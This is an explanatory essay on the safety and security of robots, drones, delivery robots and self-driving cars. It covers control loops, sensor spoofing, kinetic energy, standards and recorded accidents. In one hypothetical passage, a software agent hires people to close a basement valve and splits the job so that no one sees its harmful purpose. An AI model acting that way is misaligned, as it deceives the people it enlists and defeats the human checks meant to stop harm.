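# Security and safety of machines that can physically alter their surroundings: robots, drones and self-driving vehicles

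## Machines that act on their surroundings: drones, mules, maintenance robots and self-driving vehicles

Robots, drones and self-driving vehicles are computers with parts that can push, lift, carry, cut or turn things. Their makers have to keep them from hurting people or breaking things when something goes wrong, and to keep hostile people from taking them over or feeding them false information. Ordinary computers raise both problems, but a moving machine can also have physical effects that nobody has to approve first. The six-premise argument that such machines carry higher stakes starts from that difference.

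An *actuator* is a part that turns a signal into motion or force, such as a motor, a brake, a gripper or the drive that opens a valve. (Villa, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Internet of Robotic Things*, use the word more loosely, for any tool that performs an action.) An *information device* outputs only data, which a person or another machine must act on before anything physical changes. A navigation app is an information device because a wrong direction has no physical effect unless the driver follows it. If the same direction goes to a steering motor, the car turns. The distinction is a little blurred in practice, since a phone contains a motor that makes it buzz, and a thermostat, which looks like a small screen, switches a boiler on and off. A sensible test is whether the output alone can change something that matters outside the device.

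In a *cyber-physical system*, computers, sensors and actuators form a loop with a physical process. According to *Cyber-Physical Systems Security* (Cardenas, 2021), Helen Gill of the US National Science Foundation coined the term in 2006. The foundation wanted to study water, transport, energy and other industries together because all were connecting computers to physical equipment and meeting the same difficulties. Self-regulating machines existed long before the term. The steam governor, which throttles an engine as it speeds up, dates from 1788. Computers and networks made it possible to place the controller far from the pump or valve it controls.

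### The loop inside a drone

Suppose a small four-rotor drone running PX4, an open-source autopilot, must hover over one spot in a field. A gust pushes it two metres east.

The drone's sensors register the change. A typical PX4 machine has motion sensors, a compass, a barometer for height and a GPS receiver. None of them is reliable alone, so a program called the estimator combines their readings into a single best guess of where the drone is and how it is tilted. A second program, the controller, compares that guess with the *setpoint*, the position the drone ought to have. In its simplest form the rule is

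u = k (r − x̂)

where r is the setpoint, x̂ the estimated position, k a constant that fixes how hard the drone reacts, and u the correction. The hat on the x matters: the controller works on the estimate and has no access to the true position.

Here the correction is in effect "lean west". Another program, which PX4 calls the mixer, converts this into a command for each motor, based on where the motors sit, and keeps the commands within set limits. Electronic speed controllers then drive the motors, the drone tilts and moves, and the sensors take new readings. The cycle repeats many times a second during flight. A correct result can be wrong by the time it arrives if it is late, which is why Cardenas treats timing as part of a computation's correctness in safety-critical systems.

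These programs exchange messages through software called *middleware*. On the drone, it includes a message bus, where the estimator publishes its position estimate and any program that needs the estimate subscribes to it. Many ground robots use ROS 2 for the same job. ROS 2's *Basic Concepts* describes its mechanism as anonymous, meaning that a program generally receives messages without identifying which program sent them. This is convenient for engineers, who in PX4's similar design can replace one block without rewriting the others, even while the system is running, according to PX4.

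Beyond the autopilot, the drone may carry a second, more powerful computer for work such as recognising objects in camera images, and a radio link joins it to a ground station where a person sets the route. There may also be remote services on the internet. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From bits to atoms*, sort all of this into four layers:

- sensors, actuators, power supply and low-level wiring;
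- the operating system, drivers and middleware;
- the software that perceives, plans and controls, which increasingly includes learned models that turn images and words into movements;
- the cloud services that send software updates, train models and collect data from a whole fleet.

A self-driving car has the same four layers, with steering, brakes and propulsion at the bottom and detailed maps, remote diagnostics and updates at the top. Robots can also send heavy computation to the cloud, though Villa and colleagues point out that this adds delay and sometimes loses data. A drone is therefore better off controlling its balance on board, but it can reasonably use the cloud for mapping.

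### Four kinds of machine

Most of the machines covered here are drones, mules, maintenance robots or self-driving vehicles. They differ a good deal in weight and speed, as one example of each will show.

| Kind | Example | Mass | Top speed | Load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | DJI FlyCart 30 | about 65 kg with batteries | about 72 km/h | about 30 kg |
| Mule | Legged Squad Support System | about 360 kg | about 11 km/h | about 180 kg |
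| Maintenance robot | Boston Dynamics Spot | about 33 kg | about 6 km/h | about 14 kg |
| Self-driving vehicle | Waymo's Jaguar I-Pace | about 2,100 kg before Waymo's equipment | about 200 km/h as built; traffic speeds in service | passengers and luggage |

A *drone* is an aircraft with no pilot on board. Many weigh under a kilogram and carry only a camera. The FlyCart, from the Chinese manufacturer DJI, delivers goods to places hard to reach by road, such as mountain sites.

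A *mule* is a wheeled, tracked or legged ground robot that carries loads. In work on sensor networks, a "data mule" is instead a robot that carries data between sensors. The name comes from the pack animal, and the first intended users were soldiers. The US Army's early attempt was a 2.5-ton, six-wheeled vehicle named MULE, whose transport version was meant to carry about a tonne. The Army cancelled that version in 2009 and the last of the other versions in 2011.

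In early 2012, four of Lockheed Martin's Squad Mission Support Systems, wheeled carriers of about 1,700 kg each, resupplied small outposts in Afghanistan. The vehicles could not tell soldiers from obstacles such as trees, so they mostly kept to roads. Soldiers once loaded one with sandbags weighing an estimated 1,800 kg, over three times the recommended load, and drove it up a 30-degree slope. Users may exceed the load limit a maker sets, so engineers can't rely on it to predict how a machine will be used.

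Boston Dynamics built the Legged Squad Support System, a four-legged machine about the size of a horse, for terrain that wheeled vehicles could not cross. It did so under a December 2009 contract with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The machine followed a human leader using stereo cameras and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, and responded to ten spoken commands, including "follow tight" and "engine off". When US Marines tried it in a 2014 exercise in Hawaii, it could cross 70 to 80 per cent of the terrain and usually got up by itself after a fall. By late 2015 the Marines had put it into storage. It was loud and hard to repair, and nobody had worked out how to fit it into a patrol. Development since 2010 had cost $42 million.

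Civilian mules have done better, though on easier ground and with lighter loads. Serve Robotics runs wheeled robots that deliver restaurant meals along pavements in US cities. In December 2026 it extended the service to three neighbourhoods on Chicago's South Side with more than 48,000 residents (CBS News, *Serve Robotics expands food delivery robot service to Chicago's South Side*, 2026).

A *maintenance robot* inspects, cleans, repairs or adjusts equipment that other people depend on. Spot, a much smaller four-legged descendant of the military pack robots, walks fixed routes through factories and power stations, reads gauges and looks for overheating parts with a thermal camera. With an optional arm it can also open doors and turn handles. The arm has only modest strength, but it matters because it lets the robot change the state of the plant as well as report on it.

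*Self-driving vehicles* are the heaviest of the four and the ones most people have encountered. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, carries paying passengers without a human driver. It built most of its service using the Jaguar I-Pace, an electric car. Since May 2026 it has also used the Ojai, a minivan that the Chinese carmaker Zeekr builds for it. The Ojai is the first vehicle with Waymo's sixth-generation equipment, which Waymo (2024) describes as 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars, with overlapping views up to 500 metres in all directions.

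### Safety, security and the three aims

*Safety* is freedom from unacceptable harm to people, property and surroundings, whatever the cause. *Security* is the protection of a system against deliberate interference. Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both. Engineers have traditionally left random faults to safety specialists and attacks to security specialists, but Feng and colleagues argue that faults and attacks often lead to similar results once a machine can move. Deliberately blinding a car's lidar is a security breach, and if the car then hits someone, it is also a safety failure.

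A *hazard* is a condition of the machine that can lead to harm, such as moving while a person is within reach. A hazard can exist without a fault. A drone that is working correctly is a hazard if it hovers at head height in a crowd, and so is a robot arm that follows its program while a technician leans into its path.

Security specialists usually divide their task into three aims. *Confidentiality* means that only the right people can read the information, *integrity* means that nobody has altered it without permission, and *availability* means that it is there when somebody needs it. *The Internet of Battle Things* (Kott, Swami and West, 2016) applies all three to networked military machines, and its list of threats to integrity includes showing false information to the sensors themselves.

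Loss of confidentiality is the most familiar case. An eavesdropper on the radio link might see the camera picture, the planned route or the pilot's position. Much of the damage is similar to that of any other leak, but the planned route also reveals where the machine will be, so someone could wait for it there.

With integrity the drone parts company with the office computer. Suppose that a false satellite signal shifts the estimated position 30 metres to the east and that the estimator accepts it. Then x̂ = x + 30, where x is the true position. The controller keeps correcting until the estimate matches the setpoint, and that happens at x = r − 30. The drone has flown itself 30 metres west, perhaps into a building, while the ground station shows it exactly on its spot. Every program has worked as its authors intended. A false number in a spreadsheet waits for a reader, whereas a false number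 in this loop becomes movement in a fraction of a second. (Other sensors may contradict the false signal, which is one reason for carrying several.)

A loss of availability can do harm much sooner in a moving machine than in a web server. Users have to wait if a web server stops for a minute, but a drone falls if its motor commands stop for a few seconds. Losing the radio link to the pilot is less serious, because designers can program a drone to land or fly home when the link goes quiet. Assessing availability for a moving machine therefore means asking which part of the control loop has become unavailable and how long the rest can manage without it.

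### How many there are, and who steers

There is no single count of these machines. Drones and maintenance robots have many owners, so the clearest figures come from companies that run their own fleets. Serve Robotics had more than 2,000 pavement robots in the United States in August 2026 (the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, *Serve結盟Grubhub擴大機器人外送版圖 進駐八大美國城市*, 2026). Waymo had about 4,000 cars in October and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, 2026).

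Those cars had covered 271.3 million miles (about 437 million km) without a human driver by the end of June 2026, by Waymo's own count, a third of them in Phoenix. State data for California show 1,528,823 driverless rides in September. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo now drives nearly half its miles without a passenger. People on the street also encounter the empty cars, so mileage measures their exposure better than the number of rides does.

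Driverless cars can still rely on human help. When a Waymo car's software cannot interpret a situation, it can send a question to a remote worker and then accept or reject the answer. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 of these workers were on duty for a fleet of 3,000 cars at the time. The typical one-way signal delay was 150 milliseconds to centres in the United States and 250 to those abroad. At 50 km/h, a car travels about two metres during the shorter delay and three and a half during the longer one, before the worker has begun to answer. Only a US-based team that handles crashes and other incidents can move a vehicle remotely, and only when it has stopped, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

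The staffing figure allows a rough check on the claim that nobody drives these cars remotely. If the whole fleet were out at once, 70 people could give each car an average of about a minute and a half of attention per hour, or nearly three minutes if half the fleet were out. That is too little for continuous remote driving but enough for frequent short interventions, and outsiders cannot tell how often those happen. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, published by Senator Edward J. Markey's office after a 2026 inquiry, records that all seven companies questioned refused to disclose how often their cars need help. Practice also varies between companies. Tesla told the senator that its staff can take over a car and drive it remotely at up to 10 miles per hour (16 km/h).

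A remote worker's advice to a self-driving car can matter as much as steering it. US crash investigators found that a Waymo car drove past a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker.

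## The argument that physical action raises the stakes, and the objections to it

In the school-bus case a person supplied the information and a machine acted on it, which reverses the usual arrangement with a navigation app. Nobody stood between the mistaken answer and the moving car. The case for protecting such machines more strictly than ordinary computers begins with that missing person, and it has six premises:

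1. The effect is direct: no person has to act between the machine's output and the physical change.
2. The effect can injure or kill, because the machine carries or controls enough energy to do so.
3. The surroundings can deceive the machine, since anyone who can alter what its sensors pick up can alter what it does.
4. Switching the machine off may not be safe, for instance when it is in the air or holding a load.
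5. No backup restores a broken bone or a cracked pipe.
6. One control system can move many machines, so a single fault or intrusion can take effect in many places at once.

The conclusion is that the safety and security stakes are higher for a machine that can move, push, carry, cut or repair things than for a device that only handles information, given the same fault or intruder.

The argument needs the injuries of premise 2 or the lasting damage of premise 5, because even a phone's buzzer satisfies premise 1, and it is harmless. Premises 3 and 6 are also true of much ordinary software, since an accounts program can accept a forged invoice and one update can reach millions of laptops. They matter more here because of premise 1. If a person always had to approve each movement, a spoofed sensor or a hijacked fleet would produce many bad suggestions but probably few injuries.

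### Where the argument comes from

In October 2008, computer scientists at the University of Washington bought three household robots (a webcam on wheels, a toy "spy" with a camera, and a small humanoid toy that could grip things) and looked for weaknesses in them. Their paper, *A Spotlight on Security and Privacy Risks with Future Household Robots* (Denning, Matuszek and colleagues, 2009), describes three ways such a machine could endanger someone's health. It could fail to do an essential job, such as dispensing medicine. It could hurt a person directly. It could also make the surroundings dangerous, for example by moving furniture to where someone would trip over it. The researchers also saw a danger in mobility itself, because a robot can bring together things that people keep apart, such as fireplace embers and curtains.

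Their experiments only modestly supported the physical part of this argument. The humanoid could pick up a set of keys but could not open a door or light a match, and the other two could only push light objects along the floor. One weakness the team considered quite serious was that a stranger might use a robot's camera to watch a child in her bedroom. This is an information harm, though a camera that can move around makes it worse. The physical danger was mostly a forecast about stronger robots they expected within five to ten years.

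Bruce Schneier, a security specialist, extended the argument from robots to everything with a network connection. In *The Internet of Things Will Be the World's Biggest Robot* (2016), he treated all connected devices as one machine. In his 2017 essay *Click Here to Kill Everyone*, he reasons that these devices together have sensors, processors and actuators, and so meet the classic definition of a robot. Computer security had mostly focused on confidentiality. Schneier argues that integrity and availability matter more once computers act on the world, and contrasts a crash that loses a spreadsheet with one that stops a pacemaker.

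The same essay describes a conflict between two ways of handling security. Makers of aircraft and medical devices try to get security right before they sell anything, because mistakes can kill people. Software companies release early and repair later, which works well enough when mistakes do little harm. A connected car needs both methods, but they interfere with each other. Some medical systems, for example, cannot receive a security fix without losing their government approval.

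Alzola Kirschgens, Zamalloa Ugarte and colleagues (2018) write in *Robot Hazards* that the damage from a hacked PC usually stays virtual, whereas a hacked robot can harm people and things. They worked for Alias Robotics, a robot-security company, and so had a commercial interest in the conclusion. Their evidence is also weaker than their claim, because it consists largely of accidents in factories and operating theatres. These accidents show that robots can injure people, but not that anyone has hacked one to do so.

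These comparisons are open to the objection that the devices differ in other ways. Feng and colleagues avoid this objection by pointing out that the same program can be harmless by itself and hazardous once engineers connect it to actuators. For example, a program that recognises objects in pictures might sometimes mistake a shadow for a wall. In a photo library this error produces a wrong label, but in a car on a motorway it may cause an emergency stop with a lorry close behind. Tests of the program alone therefore cannot establish whether the car is safe.

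They add that physical motion can amplify an error before anything corrects it. For example, if the hovering drone's estimate of its tilt is wrong by two degrees, it accelerates sideways at about a third of a metre per second squared (the strength of gravity, 9.8, times the tilt in radians, 0.035). Ignoring air resistance and assuming no other sensor reveals the drift, it is about 4 metres off after five seconds and 17 metres off after ten. Doubling the delay quadruples the error, whereas a wrong label in a photo library does not get worse with time.

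Denning and colleagues define a robot as having sensors, actuators and mobility, and they expressly exclude an oven with electronic controls, but Schneier includes ovens among his examples. An oven's heating element moves nothing, so it is not strictly an actuator, yet it can start a fire while nobody is in the room. Premise 1 is therefore true of more than robots, and mobility is better understood as increasing the danger than as making an effect direct.

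### How many chances someone has to refuse

An effect is direct if no person can stop a wrong output before it becomes a physical change. A chance to intervene is worth little unless the person sees the output in time, knows enough to recognise that it is wrong, and has some way to stop it.

A supervisor with a stop button is a weaker safeguard than a person who must approve each action, because a machine that doesn't need approval will go ahead with a mistake if the supervisor isn't paying attention. The faster the machine moves, the weaker this safeguard becomes. If the supervisor takes a second and a half to react, a robot walking at 6 km/h will travel another 2.5 metres before it starts braking, and a car at 50 km/h will travel another 21.

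Some cases near the boundary are hard to classify, and counting the chances helps with most of them.

**A software agent that hires a person.** Suppose that a program advertises online for someone to close a valve in a basement. The worker can ask questions, look at the valve and walk away, and the caretaker who has to unlock the basement can refuse as well. If each person stops a fraction p of harmful requests, and n people judge independently, the fraction that gets through is

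(1 − p)ⁿ

If each of two people independently has a probability p of 0.9 of stopping a harmful request, one such request in a hundred succeeds. Independence is a strong assumption, because a caretaker may open the door without checking anything if the worker seems to know what he is doing. The agent could also divide the job so that each person sees only an innocent part, which would push p towards zero however many people took part. The agent is still an information device, but if it can pay or persuade somebody, it can reach nearly anything human hands can reach.

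**A satnav that misleads a driver.** The driver can refuse the directions at every turning and can usually see when they are wrong, but sometimes there is much less evidence on the road. In September 2022 a man in North Carolina drowned after his car went off a collapsed bridge. Schoenbaum (2023) reports that his family sued Google for negligence, alleging that he was following its map and that people had told the company about the collapse. According to WHYY's *Google sued for negligence after man drove off collapsed bridge*, the bridge had been down for nine years, and state troopers had said that there were no barriers or warning signs. If that account is right, the driver was in full control of the car but had almost no way to tell that the directions were wrong.

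A less serious case in Edinburgh shows how two checks can fail to be independent. Fortune (2024) quotes a delivery driver whose vehicle got stuck on a flight of steps: "I was just following the satnav." The driver also remembered using that street before. The map and the driver's memory were out of date in the same way, so the second check repeated the first one's error.

A 3D printer builds an object in layers, using motors to move a hot nozzle. Somebody has to start the job, but few people can read a design file well enough to predict every movement, and long prints often run with nobody watching. The person starting the job therefore has only a rather weak chance to refuse a harmful print. Someone can also reject the finished part before fitting it to a machine, but this chance is of little use if the flaw is hidden inside, as it would be in a sabotaged part.

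A thermostat switches the boiler without asking anyone, so by a strict count it belongs with the drone. That seems wrong because the thermostat's effect, though direct, is slow. A house takes hours to become dangerously cold, and a healthy adult will notice and override the setting long before then. How much the delay helps depends on who is at home, since a baby cannot override the setting and the pipes may freeze in an empty house. According to Schneier, security researchers showed in August 2016 that ransomware, software that locks a system until the owner pays, can work on a smart thermostat.

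An **industrial controller** is a small computer that opens valves and runs motors in a factory or waterworks. It, too, acts without human approval, many times a minute. But the plant around it has further safeguards, which Cardenas describes as layers of protection: alarms that call an operator, automatic shutdown, relief valves that let out excess pressure, and banks that contain a spill. A relief valve can have much the same effect as a person refusing a command, because its spring works independently of the controller. Few robots have this much protective equipment around them, and a mobile robot cannot bring a containment bank with it.

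*The Future Internet of Things and Security of its Control Systems* (Blowers, Iribarne and colleagues, 2016) also notes that engineers designed industrial control systems assuming they would have no connection to the outside world, so an intruder would have had to get past people to reach them. Network connections have removed that protection in many plants. The Hacker News' *Critical CODESYS Flaw Lets Hackers Take Over Industrial Controllers Without a Password* (2026) describes a weakness in control software that many manufacturers build into their products. An attacker who can reach a controller's programming interface over a network can run code on the controller without a password and without anyone at the plant making a mistake. Researchers demonstrated this on a real controller in a laboratory. By early December 2026, there were no known attacks, and half of the 26 affected products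 had a fix. Nobody has shown that the weakness would defeat a certified safety function, so protective layers outside the controller may still work.

It is sensible to classify a machine by everything it can do to its surroundings, whatever its owner bought it for. A drone bought only to take pictures is more than an information device, because its motors also receive commands, and people cannot refuse those as they can ignore a picture. Denning and colleagues made the same point about their webcam on wheels, which could trip an unsteady elderly person, particularly one who could not hear it coming. Alzola Kirschgens and colleagues recount that in 2016 a security robot of about 136 kg, patrolling a shopping centre in California, knocked down a 16-month-old child and kept moving. The child was not seriously hurt.

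The cases support a weaker form of premise 1. The number of people who could intervene is a fair first guide to how much room there is for correction, but how much time they have and what they know can matter more. A thermostat with nobody in the loop may leave more room for correction than a satnav with an attentive driver.

### Information systems also kill

One objection is that computers that move nothing have also contributed to deaths. On 3 June 2024 criminals attacked Synnovis, which runs laboratories for hospitals and family doctors in south-east London. They encrypted its files, and blood tests slowed down or stopped. BBC's *Ransomware attack contributed to patient's death* (2025) reports that the two worst-affected hospital trusts cancelled more than 10,000 appointments. Staff recorded nearly 600 incidents linked to the attack, and patients' care suffered in 170 of them. The King's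 College Hospital trust investigated one unexpected death and found that several factors had contributed, including a long wait, caused by the attack, for a blood test result. Claims Journal's *Cyberattack on UK Health Firm Contributed to Patient Death* (2025) calls this the first known case in which health officials publicly confirmed that a cyberattack had contributed to a patient's death.

There is also statistical evidence, which matters because one death with several causes is weak support for a general claim. In *Hacked to Pieces*, Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026) studied ransomware attacks on American hospitals using claims records from Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people. In an earlier manuscript of the paper, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay report finding 74 attacks between 2016 and 2021, which hit 163 hospitals. They compared those hospitals before and during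 the attack with others in the same state but outside the immediate area. To study deaths, they looked at patients who were already in hospital when the attack began, which is a good choice because an attack changes who comes in afterwards.

Among those patients, deaths in hospital rose by 34 to 38 per cent, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). This is a relative increase, so if 3 in 100 such patients would normally have died, about 4 in 100 did. It is considerably better evidence that deliberate attacks on computers kill people than the accident reports in *Robot Hazards* are that attacks on robots do. Attacks on hospitals have continued. DysruptionHub's *Cyberattack diverts critical patients from Community Medical Center in Nebraska* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a hospital in Falls City diverted critical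 patients and switched to paper records after an attack.

Besides supplying a counterexample, the objection exposes a gap in premise 1, which assumes that the danger is a wrong instruction and that a person in between might refuse it. The doctors in London had plenty of opportunity to refuse a bad instruction, but their problem was a test result that never arrived. Having a person in the middle gives hardly any protection against missing information, although it does help against false information.

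The usual reply is that the two sorts of system differ in degree. This seems right, but it weakens the argument. The hospital attack did its harm through the first of the three routes that Denning and colleagues listed, the failure to do an essential job. An information system can do great harm in this way when very ill people depend on it. A machine with actuators can fail in the same way, but it can also strike someone who never relied on it, such as a pedestrian, or put an obstacle in their path. These extra routes to harm are a real difference, but they do not make every such machine more dangerous than every computer. A laboratory's records deserve stronger protection than a toy robot, and it would be a misuse of the argument to move money from hospital networks to toy robots.

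On this reading, the conclusion holds only when other things are equal. Adding actuators to a given system raises the stakes of its faults. Whether a robot's faults matter more than those of an unrelated computer depends on facts about both, such as how much force the robot can exert and who relies on the computer.

### Local machines and data that travels

A second objection is that physical harm has a limited reach. A robot arm can hit only people near it, and a pavement robot endangers one stretch of pavement at a time, whereas stolen data can go anywhere and its owner can never be sure of recovering every copy. The London attack did both kinds of damage. The delayed tests harmed patients of particular hospitals and surgeries, and that harm stopped spreading once the laboratories recovered. The attackers also stole patient data, which cannot be made secret again. Premise 5 therefore describes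 a property that leaks share with physical damage, since a backup can replace lost data but cannot undo a disclosure.

Disruption can travel as well. About 4 per cent of American hospitals suffered a ransomware attack in the years that McGlave and colleagues studied, but roughly one hospital market in four felt the effects, because neighbouring hospitals took in the displaced patients. (Deaths did not measurably rise at those neighbours, so what spread was mainly the workload.)

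Part of the answer is that an attacker can control a machine from far beyond the machine's own physical reach. Schneier observes that a householder need only worry about burglars who live near enough to bother, whereas the owner of a network has to worry about the best attacker anywhere, who may also write the tool that everyone else uses. A connected robot does harm locally, but the person responsible may be on another continent. Under Premise 6, the harm also multiplies, since an intruder who controls a fleet can cause local harm wherever the fleet operates. Computer Weekly's *Why embodied AI security extends beyond the robot* (2026) predicts that attackers will target the credentials, cloud services and update channels that control such machines.

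Multiplication does not fully answer the objection, because the physical harm is still limited by the number of machines and by who happens to be near them, and a leak has no such limit. A theft of medical records can hurt a patient who has moved abroad, while someone who controlled every delivery robot in Chicago could injure only people in Chicago. The robots would do worse things to fewer people, and there is no agreed way to weigh a broken leg against ten thousand exposed medical histories. For a single machine with modest strength, the data it holds may well be the larger worry, as it was for the household robots of 2009. Physical harm becomes a greater concern as machines become heavier, faster and more numerous.

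## How much harm one machine can do, and how much has been recorded

Extra speed adds to a machine's danger more quickly than extra weight. Anything that moves carries *kinetic energy*, which a brake, a wall or a person has to absorb when it stops. In joules (J), this energy is

E = ½ m v²

where m is the mass in kilograms and v the speed in metres per second. Twice the mass gives twice the energy, but twice the speed gives four times as much. A machine that is off the ground can also fall. Ignoring air resistance, it gains

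E = m g h

on the way down, where g is the strength of gravity (9.8) and h the height in metres. An apple that falls one metre lands with about one joule.

| Machine | Mass | Motion | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spot | 33 kg | walking at 6 km/h | about 46 J |
| Small drone | 0.9 kg | flying at 15 m/s (54 km/h) | about 101 J |
| The same drone | 0.9 kg | falling 50 m, ignoring air | about 441 J |
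| Loaded mule | 600 kg | moving at 2 m/s (7 km/h) | 1,200 J |
| FlyCart 30, no cargo | 65 kg | flying at 72 km/h | about 13,000 J |
| Self-driving car | 2,500 kg | driving at 13.4 m/s (48 km/h) | about 224,000 J |

The car weighs about four times as much as the mule but has almost 190 times its kinetic energy, because it moves nearly seven times as fast. Spot weighs 37 times as much as the small drone but has less than half the drone's kinetic energy on level ground. If Spot fell three metres down a stairwell, it would land with about 970 J.

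The figure for the falling drone is too high because air resistance would slow it. If the drone tumbles with about 0.05 square metres facing the air and a drag coefficient of 1, it lands at about 17 m/s with roughly 130 J, which is still more energy than it had in level flight.

### Limits on how hard a machine may hit someone

The United States sets injury limits for drones that fly over people. A Category 2 drone must not cause an injury as severe as one from a rigid object that transfers 11 foot-pounds (about 15 J) to a person. For Category 3 drones, which may not fly over open-air crowds, the figure is 25 foot-pounds (about 34 J), according to eCFR's *Category 3 operations*. The small drone in the table has 15 J of kinetic energy at 5.8 m/s, or after a fall of 1.7 metres. At 15 m/s, it has about three times the Category 3 figure.

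This does not necessarily put it outside the rule, which limits the injury and uses a rigid object only as the comparison. The average force in an impact is

F = E / d

where d is the distance over which the object comes to a stop. If a hard shell stops within 1 centimetre, 101 J produces an average force of about 10,000 newtons. If the drone's arms fold and it crumples over 10 centimetres, the force is about 1,000 newtons, roughly the weight of a 100 kg person. A drone that glances off someone's shoulder also keeps part of its energy.

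ISO 10218, the international standard for industrial robots, came out in a new edition in February 2025. Its second part now includes the limits for *cobots*, robots that share a workspace with people, which used to be in a separate specification. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* explains that the limits on force matter most for broad contact with a padded arm, and the limits on pressure matter most for edges and tools. Pressure is force divided by area. A push of 50 newtons from a flat surface of 50 square centimetres is harmless to most people, but the same push through a screwdriver tip of 5 square millimetres produces a thousand times the pressure.

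The standard also distinguishes between a person whom the robot pushes aside and one whom it clamps in place. The mule shows how much this matters. Suppose that it runs into a 70 kg pedestrian who is free to move, and that the two then move on together. The energy that goes into the impact is

E = ½ × (m₁ m₂ / (m₁ + m₂)) × v²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses. This comes to about 125 J, because the mule keeps most of its energy. If the pedestrian has a wall behind them, the impact may have to absorb the full 1,200 J, and the motors may go on pushing afterwards.

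Slowing a machine down greatly reduces the energy of a collision. IBF Solutions lists a compulsory reduced-speed function of at most 250 millimetres per second for industrial robots, and at that speed even the 600 kg mule would have only 19 J of kinetic energy. Low speed is less effective against crushing, since a strong motor can crush a hand while hardly moving.

Many of the machines covered here fall outside these limits. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the first part of the standard, excludes airborne, military and medical robots, consumer products, and service robots in places open to the public. The second part, ISO (2025), also excludes situations in which the public has access. The standard therefore requires a cobot in a car factory to meet force and pressure limits designed for adult workers, but does not apply those limits to a delivery robot that encounters toddlers on the pavement.

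### What the energy figure leaves out

A propeller can do serious damage with little energy because its edge is thin, so both US drone categories also forbid exposed rotating parts that would cut skin. In the Federal Register (2021), the Federal Aviation Administration compares this with the reasoning behind car window rules. Regulators recognised that a cut to the face can be medically minor and still disfigure someone. The danger is greater for eyes. In 2015 a toddler in Worcestershire, England, lost an eye to the propeller of a neighbour's drone after it clipped a tree.

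Batteries hold much more energy than the motion they power. A 60-watt-hour battery, a realistic size for a 0.9 kg drone, stores about 216,000 J, nearly as much as the kinetic energy of the car in the table. In normal use the battery releases this energy during half an hour of flight, but a damaged lithium battery can release much of it as fire.

A robot's load can do more harm than the robot itself. On 14 November 2026, a boy who had briefly looked behind him walked into a serving robot carrying hot beef soup in a restaurant in Pocheon, South Korea. The soup spilled on his arm and caused second-degree burns. According to The Korea Daily's *Serving Robot Accident* (2026), the doctors want to check the burn over the next year. The boy's guardian argued that the robot should have had covers and carried hot dishes lower. These measures might have prevented the burn without changing the robot's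 kinetic energy.

A machine can also cause harm with energy that comes from something else. On 26 October 2026 a delivery robot crossed a street in Tallinn against a red light, and a bus driver braked hard. Standing passengers fell, and as many as nine were hurt, as Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026) reports. The energy that threw them to the floor came from the bus, whereas a robot as heavy as Spot moving at walking pace would have carried less than 50 J.

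Premise 2 therefore needs a small amendment, because it covers only the energy that a machine carries or controls. The Tallinn robot contributed to passengers' injuries by being in the wrong place, although it neither carried nor controlled what hurt them. Kinetic energy remains a good guide to the worst that a machine can do by hitting someone, but a poor one to what it can do by cutting, trapping, burning or getting in the way.

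### Factories and operating theatres

An industrial robot first killed someone in 1979. Robert Williams, a 25-year-old worker at a Ford casting plant in Michigan, had climbed into a storage rack to count parts when a robot arm that fetched them struck his head. Alzola Kirschgens and colleagues write that the arm kept working for half an hour before anyone found his body. The plant had no fence around the robot and no alarm to warn of its approach.

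In 1981, a robot's arm pinned Kenji Urada against another machine at a Kawasaki plant in Japan. He had apparently jumped over a fence that would have cut the robot's power if he had unhooked it. In 2016, a robot in an Alabama car-parts factory crushed Regina Allen Elsea, who was 20. US safety officials later announced 23 violations at the plant.

The totals are much less reliable than these individual accounts. Alzola Kirschgens and colleagues cite US government data showing at least 33 deaths and injuries from industrial robots over the three decades to 2014, roughly one a year. They also cite a 2013 work that estimated more than 100 accidents a year in Germany. German factories are unlikely to have been a hundred times as dangerous, so the two figures probably count different things. Neither can support a claim about today's robots, which are more numerous and often work without fences.

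The same paper cites at least 144 deaths and more than 1,000 injuries in connection with robotic surgery between 2000 and 2013. The events included uncontrolled movements, electrical sparks and burnt tissue. A robot with instruments inside a patient can be dangerous without being heavy or fast. But a patient can die during robotic surgery for reasons unrelated to the robot, so the death count probably overstates how many deaths the robots caused.

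### Drones, delivery robots and humanoids

Small drones have hurt people by impact as well as with their blades. In December 2024, a drone left its course during a light show in Orlando, Florida, and hit a seven-year-old boy, who needed heart surgery. The following month, a drone punched a hole in the wing of an aircraft fighting wildfires in Los Angeles, grounding it for repairs. These cases show the harm a small drone can do, but estimating how often it happens would require a count of flights over people.

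The record of delivery robots is patchy too, and accounts of the same event can conflict. In the Tallinn case, *Passengers injured after collision between bus and delivery robot in Tallinn* (Loštšin, 2026) reports that the robot left before the police arrived. Its operator, Starship Technologies, answered that the robot's data showed it moving to a safe spot beside the road and waiting there for several minutes. The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing* adds the company's explanation that the robot misread the signal because of the night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the alignment of the pedestrian and vehicle lights. Starship sent its other robots around the junction while it investigated.

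In August 2026 a cyclist in the Russian city of Nizhny Novgorod went to hospital with concussion and a cut head. Witnesses described a collision with a delivery robot, according to НИА Нижний Новгород's *Велосипедист пострадал после столкновения с роботом-курьером в Нижнем Новгороде* (2026). Yandex, the company behind the robot, told the news agency that the machine had been moving very slowly and had stopped several metres away, according to НИА Нижний Новгород's *Стали известны детали ДТП с роботом‑курьером в Нижнем Новгороде* (2026). Both accounts might be partly true if the cyclist swerved to avoid the robot. In such cases the company holds the sensor data and has the most to lose, which is a good reason for an independent investigator to see the recordings.

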